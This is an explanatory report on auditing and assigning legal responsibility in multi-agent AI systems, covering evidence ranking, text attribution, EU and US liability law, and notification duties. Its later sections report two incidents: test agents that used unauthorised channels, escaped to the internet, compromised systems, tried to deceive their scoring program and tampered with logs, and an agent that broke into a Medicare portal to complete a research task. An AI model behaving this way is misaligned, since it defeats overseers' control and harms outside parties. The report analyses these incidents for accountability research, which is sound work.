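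Both domains are simulations, and the deletion test was not part of Arslan's original plan. He expected that telling agents they shared responsibility would make them report fewer problems, especially in longer chains, but found no support for this. The deletion result is still fairly strong because it held for four auditing models and both domains.

Arslan suggests storing conclusions separately from observations, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from the auditor at first. For the disputed payment, the auditor would read the messages and the bank record and write down a provisional finding before reading the vendor's claim that the number was already wrong.

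### Recovering the author from the text alone

Sometimes only the final text survives, for instance when an employee copies a report by several agents into an email. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues describe this as a normal result of using agents from several vendors, since each may hold only part of the record. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a possible remedy, implicit execution tracing, to identify which agent wrote each passage.

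The method has to be in place before the agents write anything. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually has several plausible choices for the next one. Each agent has a secret key that makes some of these choices slightly more likely. Readers will not notice this, but an auditor with a register of all the keys can check which one fits a passage best. A program examines the text 64 tokens at a time and marks a change of author where the best-fitting key changes.

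In simulated conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing text-marking methods, adapted to the same task, reached 74.4% to 84.2%, so the improvement is modest. General language models that had to guess from the text which agent wrote each part assigned less than a third of the tokens correctly.

A second test on the Who&When logs measured how often a language model named the agent responsible for the failure. It did so in only 33.1% to 54.2% of the logs with all names intact, and in 21.5% to 24.5% after the researchers removed the names and recovered them from the marks. The earlier figure of over 80% measures something different, the share of text that the method assigned to its true author, and an auditor who knows who wrote every sentence could still blame the wrong agent.

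Without the marks, the model found the right agent in at most 4.2% of the logs, because the text no longer named any agents. Recovering the names improved on that but didn't make the attribution reliable. Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 29.1% on the short Who&When logs, which this test mainly used, so an auditor who picked at random from a list of the agents could have done better.

It is also unclear how much the marks affect attribution when the names are intact. Nian and colleagues say they used Llama-3.1-8B for the evaluation, but their comparison figures for unmarked logs are identical to those Zhang and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o.

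The marks survive some editing. Shortening the text had little effect, but translating it into Chinese and back reduced the share of correctly assigned tokens by about five percentage points. The method assumes that every agent cooperates, and the researchers did not test it against someone who deliberately removes or forges marks. It would probably not help with the disputed account number, because a bank instruction is short and leaves the agent almost no choice of words. It also can't show where an agent got its information. *Auditable Agents* points out that recovering evidence afterwards does not replace good logging, because it cannot supply details that nobody recorded.

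### Ranking evidence by its independence

Arslan concludes that an auditor needs evidence sufficiently independent of the conclusions under review. The procedure below applies this idea to a disputed payment. It follows from the studies above, but none of them tested the whole procedure.

1. Write down the disputed fact and the party it concerns. Here the fact is whether the payment agent sent the account number ending in 4471, and the party is the company that runs the agent.
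2. Copy the surviving records before anyone can change them. Ask the bank and the vendor for their records directly, so that they do not pass through the payment agent's team.
3. For each item, note who wrote it, who could have altered it and what it was based on. If two reports rely on the same log, count them as one source.
4. Rank the items by their independence from the party concerned.
5. Read the observations in that order and write down a provisional finding before reading anyone's conclusion.
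6. If the log is long, use automated attribution to choose which steps to examine first. If the system can run again, change the suspected step and check whether the outcome changes.
7. Answer the three questions separately, and write "unknown" where the only evidence comes from the party that benefits from it.

For the claim that the payment agent sent the right number, the ranking could look like this:

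| Rank | Evidence | Why it has this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A receipt signed by the vendor, with a hash of the instruction it received | The vendor has no reason to support the company's claim |
| 2 | A copy of the instruction kept by the company's network gateway | The agent's team cannot change it, but it still belongs to the company |
| 3 | The payment agent's own signed log | The signature protects the entry from later changes, but the agent may have recorded something it did not send |
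| 4 | The payment agent's explanation after the failure | The agent may produce a plausible account that does not match what it did |
| 5 | The opinion of an AI auditor that read only the agent's log and explanation | It adds no new evidence |

The ranking of the records depends on the claim being tested. If the company accuses the vendor of altering the number, a vendor receipt that supports the vendor is no longer independent evidence, and neither is the gateway copy, which comes from the company. The bank's record is independent of both parties, but it shows only that the transfer agent sent 9926, not where that number came from. A highly ranked record can still be wrong. If the gateway copy and the vendor's receipt disagree, the auditor has to explain the difference before relying on either.

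If the vendor's receipt turns up and its hash matches an instruction with the number ending in 4471, the number must have changed after the vendor received it. The auditor still cannot tell whether a programming fault or a person changed it, because the vendor's log is missing. If there is neither a receipt nor a gateway copy, the auditor cannot tell which side introduced the error. Who bears the loss may then depend on the contract and on legal rules about who has to prove what.

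## Establishing which person or organisation must answer

Suppose the vendor's missing log turns up and shows that its transfer agent changed the account number. The auditor now knows which component failed, but still has to connect it to a person or organisation that can explain the loss, compensate for it or face a sanction.

### From an agent to a legal party

Different parties may have to do these three things. For instance, the vendor's engineers may be the only people who can explain the changed number, and a regulator can punish only a party that broke a rule that the regulator enforces. The auditor can make the connection in four steps.

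1. For each agent in the chain, find the organisation that ran it that day, from contracts and account registers.
2. Add the organisations that built the agent, trained its model and supplied its tools.
3. Write down what each had promised by contract and what the law required of it.
4. Name who can explain, who can pay and whom a court or regulator could sanction. Leave a space empty if nobody fits.

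| Role | In the supplier payment | What it can usually explain | How it may have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The vendor that built the transfer agent, and the firm that trained its model | Design, tests, known faults | Damages under a contract or for a defective product |
| Deployer | The company that runs the payment system | Why it used agents, and within what limits | The debt to the supplier |
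| Tool provider | The firm whose software looks up bank details | What the tool returned | Its contract with the company or the vendor |
| User | The manager who approves payments | What she saw and why she approved | Discipline, if she neglected a duty |

The table is simplified. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, use a model with only a developer, a deployer and a user, such as an aircraft maker, an airline and its passengers. They point out that each stage can involve many firms and that one firm can have several roles. Here the vendor both built the transfer agent and runs it.

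### Four liability gaps

Custers and colleagues define a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility. Whether such a gap exists is a separate question from whether anyone is morally responsible at all. They distinguish four kinds of liability gap, each of which could arise after the wrong payment.

- Nobody is liable. The transfer agent worked as its maker intended, no member of staff was careless, and no rule imposes liability without fault.
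- The wrong party is liable. The manager bears the loss because she was the person nearest to the payment.
- Several parties are liable and blame each other. The company points to the vendor, the vendor to the model's developer, and nobody pays.
- Legal regimes compete. The vendor relies on a contract that limits its liability, the company argues that the software was defective, and each avoids the rules that would make it pay.

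Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one liable party. This helps when the parties blame each other, but not when nobody is liable.

Custers and colleagues propose that the law should presume every party in the chain liable unless it proves that it owed no duty of care. They would also allow partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. A vendor that noticed a run of changed account numbers would then have to warn the company, even if it could not tell which numbers were right. They accept that their approach could discourage innovation, would need courts to work out the details and may leave some gaps. Their proposal is a moral argument about future rules and does not describe any country's law.

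### What the EU AI Act requires of a decision chain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build and use AI but does not give injured people a right to compensation. Its main duties on records and oversight apply to high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Paying a supplier is not listed as a high-risk use, so the company in the example would probably have none of these duties.

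| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | What it leaves open for several agents |
|---|---|---|
| The system records events automatically throughout its life (Article 12) | The provider, the Act's name for the developer | The general rule does not require fields for delegation, owner or approver |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Nobody has to join the logs of different firms into one chain |
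| People can understand, override and stop the system (Articles 14 and 26) | The provider designs for this, and the deployer appoints people with the competence, training and authority | A person who oversees one agent may not see the agents it calls |
| A written agreement with suppliers of tools and components (Article 25) | The provider and each supplier | An orchestrator may choose a supplier during the task, when no agreement exists |

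Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera, has a stricter rule. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, and the log must identify them. Auditors of other kinds of systems can't assume that a lawful log names the approver.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

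### Claims for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, does provide compensation. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

Suppose an agent that controls a home's heating relies on another company's forecasting agent, turns the heating off during a frost, and the pipes burst. The owner would have four aids to proof:

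- Disclosure: once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- Presumed defect: the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
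- Presumed cause: if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- Excessive difficulty: if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the owner has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. If the makers of both agents are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several.

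It is harder to decide whether the forecasting agent counts as part of the heating product. The Directive covers components that the manufacturer integrates or connects, or lets others integrate or connect. If the heating agent found the forecasting agent by itself, a court would have to decide whether the manufacturer had authorised the connection, and the text does not settle this.

Disclosure rules also don't help if nobody kept the records. A claimant normally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months. A manufacturer that deletes its logs after seven months may have nothing left to disclose and no evidence to rebut a presumption.

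The Directive protects only individuals, and only against harm such as injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Neither the company nor the supplier could use it to recover the €18,400, so they depend on their contracts and national law.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claimants who rely on fault therefore still have to prove it under each country's rules.

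### Chains that cross several companies in US law

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, so a defendant can still argue that another company was at fault.

In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan, a law student, argues that such laws assume one developer, one deployer and one user. Suppose company X's agent passes a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and the harm comes from their interaction. She identifies a problem with each of three legal routes:

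- The law on component parts assumes that a maker chose the parts beforehand. Here a program put them together during the task.
- An employer answers for its staff under the doctrine of respondeat superior, but applying this to agents requires a principal who authorised the action. Nobody may have authorised this combination of agents.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable for one harm, but to divide the fault they need a record of what passed between the agents.

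She recommends mandatory logs at every handover, a verifiable identity that connects each agent to its developer, and a rule for dividing liability. One of her options for that rule is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would give the injured party someone to sue, but the developer may have had no say in which outside agents a customer allowed. The post is a legal argument and cites no court decision on a multi-agent case.

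### Official guidance on agents

Governments have also published guidance. It has no legal force of its own, but a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, is the most useful study for finding who can act. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the governance the agents share.

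| Tier | Form in the payment example | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The company runs every agent | The company alone |
| Federated governance | The vendor's transfer agent works under agreed rules | The company and the vendor, through those rules |
| Open environment | The payment agent deals with an unknown agent on the internet | No single party |

An auditor can use the tiers to check a list of owners. The treasury manager can own only the decision to deal with an unknown outside agent. Naming her as the agent's owner would give her a duty she has no power to fulfil. The study makes no policy recommendations, and the government states that publishing it does not commit the government to any course of action.

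The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, its concept paper describes how existing standards for managing identities could apply to agents. That would help with the first step of the procedure, but verifying an agent's identity doesn't show who must pay. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, which she describes as the first government framework specifically for agents.

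In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber defence, tells large organisations to appoint a named executive to answer for the risks from both their own use of AI and attackers' use of it. Outsiders then have a specific person to question.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models under reduced safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, escaped to the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably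 carried it out. It published its first statement the next day.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that nobody had authorised. They spent days trying to deceive the program that scored the test, and also tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the company noze's summary of the report, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack. It says they apparently wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

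The investigators could therefore reconstruct the group's actions in some detail, but their evidence had limits. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. The report's opening, reposted by beSpacific (2026), states that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

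The period before the attack matters more for accountability. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the technical findings dates the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An auditor would learn more from asking who had the duty to act on those signs than from ranking 700 agents by their contribution. OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response is relevant because warnings must reach someone with the power to stop a test.

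OpenAI answered as an organisation. It accepted that its models were the source, published a technical report and let in outside investigators. The agents were easy to trace to a company because one company ran them all. But OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence, and a commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong objected to the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if necessary. METR had already asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

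### Where notice failed in the Medicare case

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. The dates below are in eastern Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June rather than 18 June, the date given in other reports.

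| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency finds the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 4 |
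| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 |

The longest delay was the 54 days before anyone knew of the breach. OpenAI found it only when it searched the records of billions of past runs, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. A notification deadline would not have shortened this delay, since such deadlines normally start when the company learns of the incident.

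It could have shortened the next 29. The portal stayed online throughout that time, and its owner was unaware of a weakness that OpenAI knew about. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information".

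The email then went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact and treated it as a technical fault to verify and repair. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of information security said it had not. The rating was defensible, because OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to patient records. But it covered only the damage to the portal and left out the significance of an agent breaking in to complete a research task.

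No rule had set a recipient or a deadline for notification. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the parliament that they had discretion over whether to notify, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. The Australian government still got an explanation, because OpenAI apologised and Kwon answered questions in public.

A sanction is much less likely. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but the Associated Press, in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, says this is unclear. The Associated Press's reading is safer, since the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the access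 was lawful.

### Planned and existing duties to notify

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. None of this is law yet, and the government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. Some headlines overstate the recommendation on reporting, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

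Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to find an employee who intended the harm, so the offence could cover cases where nobody is currently liable. But the offence as described applies to the model's developer. If another company deployed the model with poor safeguards, the offence might apply to the wrong company, or the two companies might argue about whose steps were reasonable.

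Services Australia, whose inbox held the email, was one of the agencies that carried out the review. The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agencies examined the government's own delay.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident centres on grave harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, so an intrusion as limited as the Medicare one might not qualify. The report also goes to the regulator, so the owner of the affected website would still depend on somebody to pass it on.

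A company can settle most of this by contract without waiting for a law. For the supplier payment, the contract could require the vendor to report any suspected wrong transfer within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. The notice would go to the treasury manager and her deputy, and the vendor would have to telephone if neither confirmed receipt within two hours. The company can test this by having the vendor send a notice about an invented transfer on a Friday evening and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the payments.
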